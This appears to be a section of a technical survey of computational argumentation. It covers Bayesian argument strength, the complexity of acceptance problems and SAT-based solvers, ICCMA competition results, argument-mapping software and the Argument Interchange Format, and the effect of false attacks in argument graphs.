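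Hahn and Oaksford criticize the weakest-link rule with an example from physics. Physicists infer that electrons exist from tracks in a cloud chamber, which they interpret as signs of electrons. That interpretation can be true only if electrons exist, so it can never be more probable than the conclusion. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, the tracks could never raise anyone's belief in electrons. Under Bayes' rule they can, because such tracks are more probable if electrons exist than if they don't.

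Pollock also had a practical reason for his rule of taking the minimum. Multiplying probabilities is correct only for independent premises, and two premises may be the same claim in different words. Checking for this can take arbitrarily long, and in first-order logic no procedure always succeeds. Taking the minimum avoids the check, which is a good reason for a program to use it but doesn't show that the answer is right.

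Pollock eventually moved towards the Bayesians on conflicting evidence. He had held that a weaker argument does not weaken a stronger one, but in 2001 he proposed subtracting the weaker argument's strength from the stronger one's. In a later example of his, Jones predicts rain and is right 90 per cent of the time, while Smith predicts no rain and is right 80 per cent of the time. Pollock thinks we may be weakly justified in expecting rain, but not if Smith is right 89 per cent of the time. With even prior odds and independent errors, Bayes' rule gives rain a probability of 0.69 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, which fits his judgment well.

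### Where would the numbers come from?

Critics such as Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis object that people in an argument can rarely put numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that a subjective probability expresses uncertainty and need not be precise. An arguer can use a coarse scale, with perhaps five points from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", or a range, and then check whether the conclusion depends on the exact value. In the rain example, suppose the ratio for the wet streets is anywhere from 4 to 16 and the ratio for the forecast anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The probability of rain is then between 0.57 and 0.91, so rain stays more likely than not, but the figure of 0.8 was too exact.

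Proponents of the Bayesian approach see its dependence on priors as an advantage, because audiences start from different beliefs. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratios can agree about the strength of the evidence but reach different conclusions. With a combined likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of rain, someone who started at 0.5 ends at 0.8, and someone who started at 0.1 ends at 0.31. With enough evidence their beliefs converge, unless one of them started at 0 or 1.

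Walton also objects that a claim and its negation can both be plausible. Suppose a small man accuses a large man of assault. The small man argues that he would never have attacked someone so much stronger, and the large man argues that he would never have attacked a small man in front of witnesses. Hahn and Oaksford see this as ordinary conflicting evidence, which has to be combined into one overall judgment. This seems right for a court that must reach a verdict. But a belief of 0.5 after two good opposing arguments looks the same as a belief of 0.5 after none, whereas an argument graph still contains both arguments.

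Bayes' rule can require a large number of probabilities. Ten yes-or-no pieces of evidence have 1,024 possible combinations, and unless we can assume independence, we need the probability of each combination both if the claim is true and if it is false. The rule is also hard to apply to claims that evidence doesn't make probable. In the dispute over the politician's illness, it is hard to say what it would mean for the illness to be more probable if newspapers are allowed to report it. Hahn and Oaksford extend their account to arguments about consequences by also counting how much people care about the outcome. "Legalising cannabis will increase heroin use" is therefore a stronger argument than "legalising cannabis will increase listening to reggae", even if both effects are equally likely. This extension covers many policy arguments, but not a conflict between privacy and the public's right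 to know.

### Reading arguments off a Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* reduces the number of probabilities we need. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. In the wet streets example, rain and cleaning both point to wet streets, and rain also points to the forecast. The network requires eight numbers instead of the 15 needed for the full set of combinations.

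But a network does not present reasons in a form that a judge or doctor can follow, so researchers have tried to extract arguments from networks. Verheij mentions work on finding support and attack relations in networks, and on building networks from common patterns of legal argument. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes a method for one class of networks that replaces the network's calculation with arguments that a program can compute quickly.

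*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) presents an algorithm that takes a network, some observations and a question, then lists the relevant arguments and puts them into words. The difficult part is deciding when to split the evidence into separate arguments. In our example, the forecast can be an argument by itself, but the street cleaning tells us nothing about rain until we know that the streets are wet, so the street cleaning and the wet streets have to stay in one argument. The algorithm looks for arguments that are independent in this sense, and their combined effect approximates the network's calculation.

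Another approach, *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013), builds a network from arguments with parts like Toulmin's. The grounds and the claim become variables, and the qualifier supplies the probabilities. An argument can run from effect to cause, as from wet streets to rain, but the network's arrows must follow the causal order and cannot form a cycle. Jones's and Smith's contradictory weather reports, which attack each other in an argument graph, therefore become two effects of the weather. If Jones and Smith are equally reliable, their reports cancel out, leaving our earlier belief about rain unchanged.

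## Computing the answer: complexity and solvers

A person can evaluate four arguments by hand, but each added argument doubles the number of possible sets. Suppose there are fifty unrelated pairs of witnesses, and the two witnesses in each pair contradict each other, as Jones and Smith did about the rain. The graph has 100 arguments and 2⁵⁰ preferred extensions, about a quadrillion. A program that listed a million of them per second would take about 36 years to finish.

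Most users only want to know whether a particular argument is accepted, which may not require listing every extension. How hard this is to decide depends on the semantics.

### Four levels of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here:

- *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.
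- *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. The standard example is *satisfiability* (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition in a list. Finding the choice may be hard, but checking it is easy.
- *coNP* contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof.
- *Π₂ᵖ*, on the second level of what is called the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "for every choice of these, is there a choice of those that works?" Even if someone proposes a counterexample, checking it means solving another hard problem.

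A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates quickly into it. The P versus NP question asks whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Almost all specialists believe they don't, but nobody has proved it.

| Semantics | Credulous acceptance (in some extension) | Sceptical acceptance (in every extension) |
|---|---|---|
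| Grounded | In P | In P |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The grounded row has a single question for credulous and skeptical acceptance, because there is only one grounded extension. Applying F repeatedly finds it in polynomial time. *Counting Complexity for Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and Meier, 2018) gives the complexity result for credulous acceptance under stable semantics, and *dynPARTIX* (2011) gives the results for both kinds of acceptance under preferred semantics.

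### A guest list as an argument graph

To show that credulous acceptance is NP-hard, we turn any satisfiability problem into a graph. Suppose a host must invite Ann or Bob, but not both. Seven arguments represent the problem:

- "Invite Ann" and "don't invite Ann" attack each other, and so do "invite Bob" and "don't invite Bob".
- The objection "nobody is coming" is attacked by "invite Ann" and "invite Bob".
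- The objection "they will quarrel" is attacked by "don't invite Ann" and "don't invite Bob".
- Both objections attack the last argument, "this guest list works".

Each of the four possible guest lists yields one stable extension. The last argument is in the two extensions whose guest lists have exactly one person. In the other two, one of the objections is accepted and defeats it. The last argument is therefore credulously accepted exactly when some guest list meets all the conditions.

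The same construction works for any list of conditions that each require at least one of several alternatives. With *n* variables and *m* conditions, the graph has 2*n* + *m* + 1 arguments, so the translation is quick. A fast method for credulous acceptance would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability. If we add the argument "no guest list works", attacked only by "this guest list works", the new argument is in every stable extension exactly when the conditions cannot all be met. Sceptical acceptance under stable semantics is therefore coNP-hard.

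### Why sceptical preferred acceptance is hardest

To show that an argument is not in every stable extension, it is enough to produce one that omits it. A program can quickly check that the set has no internal conflict and attacks every argument outside it.

A preferred extension that omits the argument is harder to check, because the program must also rule out every larger admissible set that contains it, and there may be exponentially many. Credulous acceptance doesn't require this check, because any admissible set containing the argument lies inside some preferred extension. The program only has to find one such admissible set.

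*QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou, 2018) gives the reduction that proves the Π₂ᵖ result. In the guest list version, Ann decides for herself whether to come, and the host can choose only about Bob. The question is whether the host has a good choice about Bob whatever Ann decides. The reduction adds three arguments that attack each other in a circle. The argument "This guest list works" attacks all three, and the first of the three attacks both options for Bob.

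If "this guest list works" is accepted, the circle is defeated. Otherwise the circle stays undecided, like the three witnesses who called each other liars, and neither option for Bob can be defended. Every preferred extension therefore includes a choice for Ann, and it contains "this guest list works" exactly when some choice about Bob is compatible with hers. Here the host can always make the opposite choice about Bob, so that argument is sceptically accepted.

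The proof depends on the cycle having odd length. Without odd cycles, preferred and stable extensions coincide, so sceptical preferred acceptance drops to coNP.

### Handing the graph to a SAT solver

Most leading programs translate the question into a satisfiability problem and pass it to a *SAT solver* instead of searching the graph themselves. SAT solvers are general-purpose programs that researchers have worked on for decades, and modern ones use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values that forces, and keeps guessing until it has a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it.

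For stable semantics, the translation uses one variable per argument, which is true if the argument is in the extension. In the burglary graph, where the alibis *a* and *b* attack each other and *c*, and *c* attacks the denial *d*, the conditions are:

- No conflicts: not both *a* and *b*; not both *a* and *c*; not both *b* and *c*; not both *c* and *d*.
- Every argument is in or has an attacker that is in: *a* or *b*; *a* or *b* or *c*; *c* or *d*.

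To find out whether *d* is sceptically accepted, we add the condition that *d* is false and ask for a solution. Then *c* must be true, so *a* and *b* must both be false, which violates "*a* or *b*". There is no solution, so every stable extension contains *d*.

Admissible sets need a second variable for each argument, which is true if some member of the set attacks that argument. The extra condition is that if *b* attacks *a* and *a* is in the set, then the set attacks *b*. (Lampis and colleagues print this condition with one negation too many, which would say that the set does *not* attack *b*.)

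Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics generally takes more than one call. To find out whether *d* is in every preferred extension, a program can proceed like this:

1. Ask the SAT solver for an admissible set without *d*. It might return {*a*}.
2. Ask for a larger admissible set that contains this one, and repeat until the set includes *d* or stops growing. Here the next answer is {*a*, *d*}.
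3. If the set has stopped growing without *d*, it is a preferred extension that omits *d*, and the answer is no.
4. If it includes *d*, none of its subsets without *d* can be preferred. Add the condition that the next set must contain something outside it, here *b* or *c*, and return to step 1.

The second round finds {*b*} and then {*b*, *d*}, and adds the condition "*a* or *c*". The third round finds nothing, because *a* and *b* conflict and no admissible set contains *c*. After five calls, the answer is yes. On some graphs, the number of rounds can grow exponentially, which reflects the extra difficulty of Π₂ᵖ.

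A single solver call can also be enough to show that an argument is not skeptically accepted under preferred semantics. If the call finds an admissible set that attacks the argument, any preferred extension containing that set must omit the argument.

### Graphs without cycles, and graphs that are nearly trees

None of this is necessary for a finite graph with no cycles, where the recipe for the grounded extension answers every question.

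Some graphs with cycles are still close to trees. A *tree decomposition* divides a graph into small overlapping groups of arguments arranged in a tree, so that every attack falls inside some group. The *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group, in the decomposition that keeps that group as small as possible. In a long debate where each argument replies only to the one before, groups of two suffice and the treewidth is 1.

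The program works through the groups from the leaves of the tree to its root. For stable semantics, it keeps a table for each group, and each row marks every member as in, attacked by an argument that is in, or not yet attacked. When an argument appears in a group for the last time, the program has processed all its attackers, so it deletes every row where the argument is still marked "not yet attacked". The running time grows exponentially only with the size of the groups.

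Fichte and colleagues calculate that the running time for stable semantics is proportional to 3ᵏ × *k* × *g*, where *k* is the width and *g* the number of groups. With a thousand groups and a width of 10, that is about 590 million steps, however many extensions the graph has. The factor 3ᵏ becomes 4ᵏ for admissible sets and 5ᵏ for complete extensions. The guaranteed running time for preferred extensions is much worse, growing as 2 to the power 2⁴ᵏ⁺¹, which is about four billion at a width of 1 and has 155 digits at a width of 2.

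Treewidth doesn't help when every argument attacks every other. If 100 candidates each argue that they alone should get a job, the graph of attacks is very regular, but its treewidth is 99. *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width* (Mahmood, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *clique-width*, a measure that stays small for graphs like this one. The paper translates argumentation problems into satisfiability problems while keeping the clique-width low, so that the solver can exploit the regularity.

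### The solver competition

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has compared solvers since 2015, when *System Descriptions of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (2015) described 18 entrants. The sixth edition, in 2025, had tracks for exact solvers, for heuristic solvers that may make mistakes, for graphs that change between queries, and for assumption-based argumentation. A "no-limits" version of the main track allowed parallel and closed-source programs. Wallner announced the final results in February 2026 in *ICCMA 2025*.

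*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes a main track that used 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each. Nearly all the queries concerned a single randomly chosen argument or asked for one extension. Each solver had 1,200 seconds and 32 GB of memory per problem. Its score was its average time per problem, with each unfinished problem counted as 2,400 seconds, so lower scores were better.

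The rankings in ICCMA's *Results and Data* give scores rather than the number of problems solved, but a score limits the number of possible failures. For example, an average of 88 over 322 graphs allows at most 11 failures. The last column below uses this calculation.

| Question | Winner | Score | Solved, out of 322 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in some preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88 | At least 311 |
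| Is it in some stable extension? | Fudge | 73 | At least 313 |
| Is it in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103 | At least 309 |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127 | At least 305 |
| Find a preferred extension | Fudge | 98 | At least 309 |
| Find a stable extension | Scallop | 99 | At least 309 |

The tasks rank in difficulty as the theory predicts, but the gaps between them are small. The best solver's score (lower is better) on sceptical preferred acceptance, the hardest class in the first table, was less than 50% higher than on credulous acceptance. Some margins between solvers are also tiny. On sceptical preferred acceptance, mu-toksia beat reducto by 127.2 to 127.9.

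These results suggest that worst-case complexity is not the main obstacle for graphs of this kind. However, most of the graphs came from generators, some of which produce random networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about real disputes.

The competition also required main-track solvers to justify many of their answers. A solver that answered "yes" to a credulous query had to supply a set containing the argument, and the organisers checked the set with a separate program. If the right answer depended on no such set existing, they checked a proof from a SAT solver.

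The track for changing graphs is closest to a live debate, where each new argument requires a fresh evaluation. Only mu-toksia and Scallop entered. Scallop was faster on three of the four tasks. The winner on sceptical preferred acceptance is unclear because the two programs disagreed about one problem, and Scallop's score is 230 in the organisers' slides but 2,349 on the results page.

In 2021, ICCMA dropped the tasks of computing the grounded extension and listing all extensions. In 2023, it also dropped counting extensions. Listing is hard even allowing for the length of the list. *Enumeration of Preferred Extensions in Almost Oriented Digraphs* (2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all preferred extensions in time polynomial in the combined size of the graph and the list.

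### Approximate and neural solvers

Solvers in the heuristics track had 60 seconds per problem and were allowed to give wrong answers. The organisers counted correct answers by checking them against the main track's results, but 66 answers remained unknown even after they allowed more time.

One approach trains a neural network to guess the answer. A *graph neural network* gives each argument a list of numbers, repeatedly updates the list using its neighbours' lists, and then converts it into a yes or a no. *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021* (2021) cites an early solver of this type, AFGCN. Its successor, FastAFGCN, competed in 2025. The table compares FastAFGCN with two of the strongest entrants.

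| Question | Scallop | Fargo-Timelimited-FLiGS | FastAFGCN (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In some preferred extension? | 304 | 301 | 226 |
| In some stable extension? | 310 | 268 | 241 |
| In every preferred extension? | 291 | 306 | 298 |
| In every stable extension? | 307 | 224 | 168 |

The neural solver, FastAFGCN, did well only on sceptical preferred acceptance, where all eight entrants did well, scoring between 284 and 306. This is probably because few randomly chosen arguments are in every preferred extension, so "no" is usually a good guess. On sceptical stable acceptance, FastAFGCN was right on little more than half the graphs. A method that relies mostly on an argument's neighbourhood will tend to miss a distant odd cycle that leaves the graph with no stable extension, and so makes every argument sceptically accepted.

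Scallop, which also competes in the exact tracks, won all the stable tasks by a wide margin. Because exact solvers finish so many problems, an approximate answer is useful only when time is very short or the graph is much larger than those in ICCMA. Such an answer also doesn't include a set of arguments that a user could check.

### When there are too many arguments to build

ICCMA's main track gives solvers a finished graph. In structured argumentation, the program must first build the graph, which can take more computation than evaluating it.

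Suppose an argument is a chain of 20 steps, and either of two rules can justify each step. These 40 rules produce 2²⁰, or about a million, arguments for the final conclusion. An objection to the starting premise attacks all of them, so the graph needs about a million arrows to record one objection. With 40 steps, there would be about a trillion arguments.

Assumption-based argumentation avoids this problem because attacks can target only assumptions, so the program can work with sets of assumptions without listing the arguments. To check that a set S defends itself, the program first finds everything S can derive to determine which assumptions S attacks. It then checks whether the assumptions that S does not attack can together derive the contrary of anything in S. If they can't, S defends itself against every attacker. Both steps take polynomial time when the rules connect basic statements,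 so credulous acceptance stays in NP even when the number of arguments is exponential.

ASPforABA, which won all six tasks in ICCMA's assumption-based track, works directly on the assumptions and rules. It uses answer-set programming, a form of logic programming based on the stable models described earlier. Its scores on the 320 problems ranged from 162 to 344, so it failed on at most 45 in any task. Apostolakis and colleagues report that other entrants solved some of the problems it missed. Of the 320 problems, 120 came from a generator designed to produce hard cases and another 120 from one modelled on a real application. The second group turned out to be computationally simple for ICCMA's questions.

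When ASPIC+ is used with preferences, a program can't always treat two arguments for the same conclusion as one, because they can differ in strength. Classical deductive argumentation takes even more computation, because checking that a single argument's premises are consistent and imply its claim already requires solving satisfiability problems.

### The bounds that lost their support in October 2026

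NP-completeness leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. A running time of 2 to the power √n is not polynomial, but it is far better than 2ⁿ. Researchers who wanted sharper lower bounds usually assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three alternatives per condition. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as the conditions are allowed more alternatives.

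In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH, and therefore SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), up to a constant in the exponent, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's summary in Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both companies' proofs have computer-checked versions.

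At least four sets of results on argumentation had assumed one of the two hypotheses:

| Work | What it had ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fichte and colleagues | Credulous acceptance under admissible, complete or stable semantics in time that grows less than exponentially with treewidth | ETH |
| Lampis and colleagues | Sceptical preferred acceptance in time that grows less than double-exponentially with treewidth | ETH |
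| Mahmood and colleagues | Similar improvements for clique-width, and much more compact translations into satisfiability | ETH |
| *Enumeration of Preferred Extensions in Almost Oriented Digraphs* | A faster algorithm for finding an admissible set by removing at most *k* arguments from a given set | SETH |

These works had concluded that the known algorithms were essentially the best possible. The algorithms still work as described, but the arguments that no algorithm can do much better no longer hold. As Computational Complexity notes, a failed hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, so the bounds may still be true, and someone may prove them another way.

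ETH implied that credulous acceptance takes exponential time even on graphs with few attacks per argument, because the guest list construction turns 3-SAT into a graph of proportional size when the number of conditions is proportional to the number of variables. This consequence does become false, since the translation into satisfiability turns such graphs into 3-SAT problems of proportional size, which the new algorithms solve in less than exponential time.

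None of this makes solvers faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. An input that large would not fit in any computer's memory. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

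The classifications in the first table hold whether or not P = NP, because completeness depends only on translations between problems. Their implications for speed do depend on P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P = NP, every question in the table has a polynomial-time algorithm, including sceptical preferred acceptance; otherwise, only those in the grounded row do.

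## Drawing arguments by hand: argument-mapping software

The ICCMA solvers start from a finished graph. In a real dispute, someone first has to read what people wrote and decide which sentences are claims, which are reasons, and what each reason supports or attacks. People drew diagrams of arguments long before Dung. Richard Whately recommended setting out an argument as a tree in *Elements of Logic* (1826), and the American jurist John Henry Wigmore charted legal evidence in the early twentieth century. Most people who diagram arguments now use software, which usually leaves the user to judge whether an argument succeeds.

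### What a map records

In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder work through a passage of the kind found in letters to the editor, which argues that dogs make better pets than cats. An *argument map* puts this main claim, or *contention*, in a box at the top. The reason, "you can play with dogs but not with cats", goes below it, and the reason supporting that, "dogs fetch balls and cats don't", goes below that.

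The step to the contention depends on a premise that the writer left out. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding it:

- The *Rabbit Rule* bans pulling a conclusion out of a hat, so every term in the conclusion must appear in a premise. "Better pets" appears only in the conclusion, so the missing premise must mention it.
- The *Holding Hands Rule* covers the remaining terms, which must each appear in two premises. "Can play with" appears in only one, so the missing premise must mention that too.

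The missing premise is therefore something like "pets you can play with make better pets than those you can't". This and the stated reason are *co-premises*, because the stated reason supports the contention only when combined with the missing one. Once the missing premise has its own box, a critic can object to it, for instance on the grounds that many elderly people prefer a docile pet.

Independent reasons get separate links to the contention. If one fails, the others still count. An objection is a reason against a claim. Mappers call an objection to an objection a *rebuttal*, though Toulmin and Pollock use the word differently.

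In ASPIC+, co-premises would be the conditions of a single rule, and independent reasons would be separate arguments. However, the hidden premise about pets functions as a defeasible rule. Mappers who follow Davies and colleagues' advice to give every reason at least two co-premises therefore put much of the uncertainty in the premises, as deductive argumentation does. A critic of the generalisation about pets then denies a premise, whereas in ASPIC+ the critic might undercut an inference.

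Argument-mapping software does not check what students type into a box, so it will accept a question, a fragment or two claims.

### Where the verdict comes from

The main tools differ in what the user enters and what the program does with it.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Source of any verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale (teaching) | Boxes for claims, reasons and objections | A coloured map and an essay outline | The user's own ratings |
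| Kialo (public debate) | Short claims for or against another claim | A tree of pros and cons | Votes |
| Argdown (plain text) | Typed statements with marks for support and attack | A map drawn automatically | None |
| OVA (research) | A text that an analyst divides into claims and links | A map in a standard data format | None, but other programs can evaluate the file |
| Carneades (research) | Arguments for and against, with weights and proof standards | A map showing which claims are acceptable | A formal rule |

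Rationale has an "Evaluate" menu, but users rate the parts of the argument themselves (Benetos, 2023, *Digital Tools for Written Argumentation*). On Kialo, participants vote on how much impact each claim has on the one above it, and the site sorts claims by their average rating. They can also vote on the main thesis, but the site doesn't calculate that result from the ratings below, so a participant can rate every objection as strong and still support the thesis. A refuted claim also keeps its rating until people vote again. The scores are useful evidence of what participants think, but they don't show which arguments survive.

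Carneades does calculate an answer. In the 2007 model behind it, which Thomas Gordon developed with Prakken and Walton, every claim has a *proof standard*, and an argument counts only if its premises hold. A lenient standard requires only one such argument for the claim. A stricter one requires an argument for the claim that outweighs every argument against it. An even stricter one requires that no argument against the claim counts.

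Suppose sunshine is a reason to go to the beach and dangerous surf is a reason not to. Going is acceptable under the lenient standard and unacceptable under the strictest, while under the middle one the result depends on the weights of the two reasons. Choosing a standard resembles choosing a semantics, except that each claim can have its own standard. For example, a criminal charge can need stronger support than a suspect's alibi.

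### A common format

A map from one tool is of little use to another unless they share a format. In 2005, researchers met in Budapest to design one, and Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues (2006), in *Towards an argument interchange format*, published the first draft. The *Argument Interchange Format* (AIF) represents an argument as a network with four main types of node:

- *I-nodes* (information) contain claims and data.
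- *RA-nodes* (rule application) represent a step from premises to a conclusion.
- *CA-nodes* (conflict application) represent one thing conflicting with another.
- *PA-nodes* (preference application) represent a preference for one thing over another.

Any connection between two claims has some rationale, which gets its own node so that other nodes can point to it. An arrow can therefore never run directly from one I-node to another. For an undercutter such as Pollock's red light, the CA-node points to the RA-node for the inference from looking red to being red.

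The core format leaves out attack, defeat and acceptability because programs can derive them from the network. Chesñevar and colleagues note that some people wanted to drop such derived attributes altogether, since different algorithms can assign different values to the same network. Dropping them is sensible, because different semantics often give different results.

A later extension adds nodes for what people say in a dialogue. "Bob says that the conference will be in Amsterdam" and "the conference will be in Amsterdam" are then separate nodes, so the parties can dispute whether Bob said it without disputing where the conference will be.

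The Argument Web is a collection of tools and data that use this format, with a database called AIFdb. Reed, Budzynska and colleagues (2017) report in *The Argument Web* that at the start of 2017 AIFdb held 11,000 arguments, with 60,000 claims in about 1.2 million words and 14 languages.

Analysts did much of this work by hand, which is slow. To map the BBC radio debate *The Moral Maze* live, Reed and colleagues used a stenographer, two people to divide the text into claims, and six to ten analysts at a touchscreen more than three metres long. The team just managed to keep up. An average 45-minute episode produced about 500 components, too many to read on one screen. The amount of manual work is a strong reason to extract maps by machine, the subject of the next section.

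### From a map to an attack graph

*On Logical Specifications of the Argument Interchange Format*, by Bex, Modgil and colleagues, shows how to turn a Rationale map about whether to go to the beach into an attack graph by way of AIF and ASPIC+. Rationale lets users support or attack the links between boxes as well as the boxes themselves, and this map does both.

| Statement | Role in the map | In AIF | In the attack graph |
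|---|---|---|---|
| It is sunny today | Reason to go | RA-node leading to "I should go" | Premise of the argument for going |
| The surf is dangerous today | Objection to going | CA-node leading to "I should go" | Attacks the argument for going |
| I'd like to have a tan | Supports the link from sunshine to going | RA-node leading to the first RA-node | Gives an argument that the step is good |
| I get sunburn easily | Objects to the same link | CA-node leading to the first RA-node | Undercuts the argument for going |
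| I run the risk of drowning | Supports the objection about the surf | RA-node leading to the first CA-node | Connected to nothing |
| I am a strong swimmer | Objects to the objection about the surf | CA-node leading to the first CA-node | Connected to nothing |

AIF preserves the whole map, with seven I-nodes, three RA-nodes and three CA-nodes. The attack graph has three attacks and eight arguments: one for each of the six statements in the table, one for going to the beach, and one with the tan as its premise and the soundness of the step as its conclusion. The surf and the sunburn each attack the argument for going, and the sunburn also attacks the argument from the tan. Nothing attacks the surf or the sunburn, so going to the beach is rejected under every semantics.

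The last two statements have no effect because basic ASPIC+ has no way to argue about whether two statements conflict. The mapmaker evidently thought that being a strong swimmer answered the dangerous surf, but the graph has no arrow for it. The argument from the tan makes no difference either, because even if nothing attacked it, it would only conclude that the step is good, which the argument for going already assumes.

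Bex and colleagues suggest instead treating the dangerous surf as a reason for a new claim, "I should not go to the beach", and being a strong swimmer as a reason to prefer the argument for going. This requires an extended version of ASPIC+, in which arguments can attack attacks.

How we read the map can reverse the outcome. Suppose we delete the sunburn. On the first reading, the surf still defeats the argument for going, and no preference can change that because the conflict goes only one way. On the second reading, the two arguments attack each other, the swimmer's preference cancels one of the attacks, and the argument for going wins. The same map therefore supports either outcome, and Bex and colleagues accept that it is sometimes necessary to find out what the mapmaker meant.

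The translation also takes only the boxes and links from Rationale, so any ratings the user gave are lost. On Kialo, information would be lost earlier, when the user enters the argument, because the site has only pros and cons. The sunburn would have to go in as a con under some claim, perhaps "it is sunny today", even though the sunburn does not contradict that claim.

Reed and colleagues describe TOAST, which converts AIF into ASPIC+ and then into an attack graph, and passes the graph to a solver called Dung-O-Matic. A user can thus get a formal verdict on a hand-drawn map, but the verdict depends on which interpretation of the map the translation uses.

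### Does drawing maps improve reasoning?

Most mapping software is for teaching, where the lack of a verdict matters less because students are meant to learn to reach their own. Davies and colleagues report that intensive mapping courses raise scores on critical thinking tests by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the typical gain from standard critical thinking courses. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the starting group to about its 79th percentile. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Claudia Álvarez Ortiz estimated the gain at about 0.7 of a standard deviation, also roughly double that of standard courses.

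Studies of argument mapping usually test participants before and after a course, then compare their gain with that of another group or with a benchmark from published reviews. Participants have included university students and intelligence analysts. The tests are standard and don't require drawing a map, so the gains don't come only from getting better at using the software.

These figures warrant caution for several reasons. A published benchmark comes from other students, who had other teachers and may have differed from the start. The 0.8 figure is for high-intensity courses, so it reflects both the maps and a great deal of practice with feedback. Separating the two would require a course with the same amount of practice on ordinary prose. Van Gelder, one of the people reporting the result, also developed Rationale and so had a stake in it.

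It's also unclear how much the software adds. Maralee Harrell reported in 2008 that mapping with pencil and paper improves critical thinking too. Benetos notes that much of the research using Rationale examines computer-aided mapping in general, without testing what Rationale's own features contribute.

The education researcher Michael Nussbaum also argued in 2012 that maps can become too complex, and that learning to draw them takes extensive coaching, time that students might better spend on the subject itself. If the aim is just to get students to consider the other side, a discussion or a simple diagram may be enough. Davies and colleagues agree that the method needs an experienced instructor. I think there is good evidence that intensive courses built around maps work, but much weaker evidence that the maps are the reason.

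### Which tools are still running

Kialo launched in 2017 and is still active in 2026. By July 2023 it had more than 18,000 public debates and 720,000 claims. The Dutch company Kritisch Denken BV bought Rationale, which began as a Windows program. Reasoning Lab (2013) announced a version that runs in any modern browser, and ten years later Benetos found Rationale operating as a paid service.

Argdown, which is open source, replaced Argunet, whose developers stopped planning new versions in October 2018, according to AlternativeTo's *argunet editor* page. OVA replaced Araucaria, which had more than 10,000 users in 80 countries between 2001 and 2010, although its last release was in 2006. ARG-tech's *OVA* (2022) page describes a third version, which is free, has public code and lets several people edit a map together.

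Argüman, a Turkish open-source project similar to Kialo, was offline by 2023, and Compendium, a tool for mapping group discussions, had its last release in 2014. It is less clear whether Carneades is still available. Davies and colleagues list it among available packages, but they also list Araucaria.

Benetos attributes the high turnover to the fact that researchers built many of the tools for particular projects and few reached the market. Teachers have since moved towards general diagramming and collaboration tools, and provide the instruction themselves. The data can outlast the software, though. Araucaria's collection of about 700 analysed arguments is now part of AIFdb, where newer programs can still read it.

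## Checking whether a claimed attack is genuine

A map can be complete and in the right format yet contain an attack that shouldn't be there. None of the semantics described so far would detect the error, because they all take the attacks as given. Dung's semantics also accept any argument that nothing attacks, however bad it is.

### One false attack

Suppose a village is arguing about its well:

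- *p*: The water looks clear, so it is safe to drink.
- *r*: A laboratory found arsenic in the water, and arsenic is invisible.
- *f*: The laboratory is two days away by post.

The laboratory's report *r* is a sound objection to *p*. Somebody also records *f* as an attack on *r*, although posting a sample does not remove arsenic from it. Without this false attack, *r* is accepted and *p* is rejected. Adding it reverses both results, because *f* defeats *r* and nothing attacks *f*. The graph has no cycles, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same result, that the water is safe. Every statement about the laboratory is true, and the only mistake is the recorded attack from *f* to *r*.

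Gradual semantics reduce the effect of a false attack but don't eliminate it. Under DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5, the false attack halves the strength of *r* from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.375, so the bad argument *p* now ranks above the good argument *r*. Leaving out a real attack can do as much damage. If nobody records that *r* attacks *p*, then *p* has no attackers and is accepted by default.

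The more attacks a graph has, the more likely it is that at least one is mislabelled. If a graph has ten attacks and someone labels each one correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

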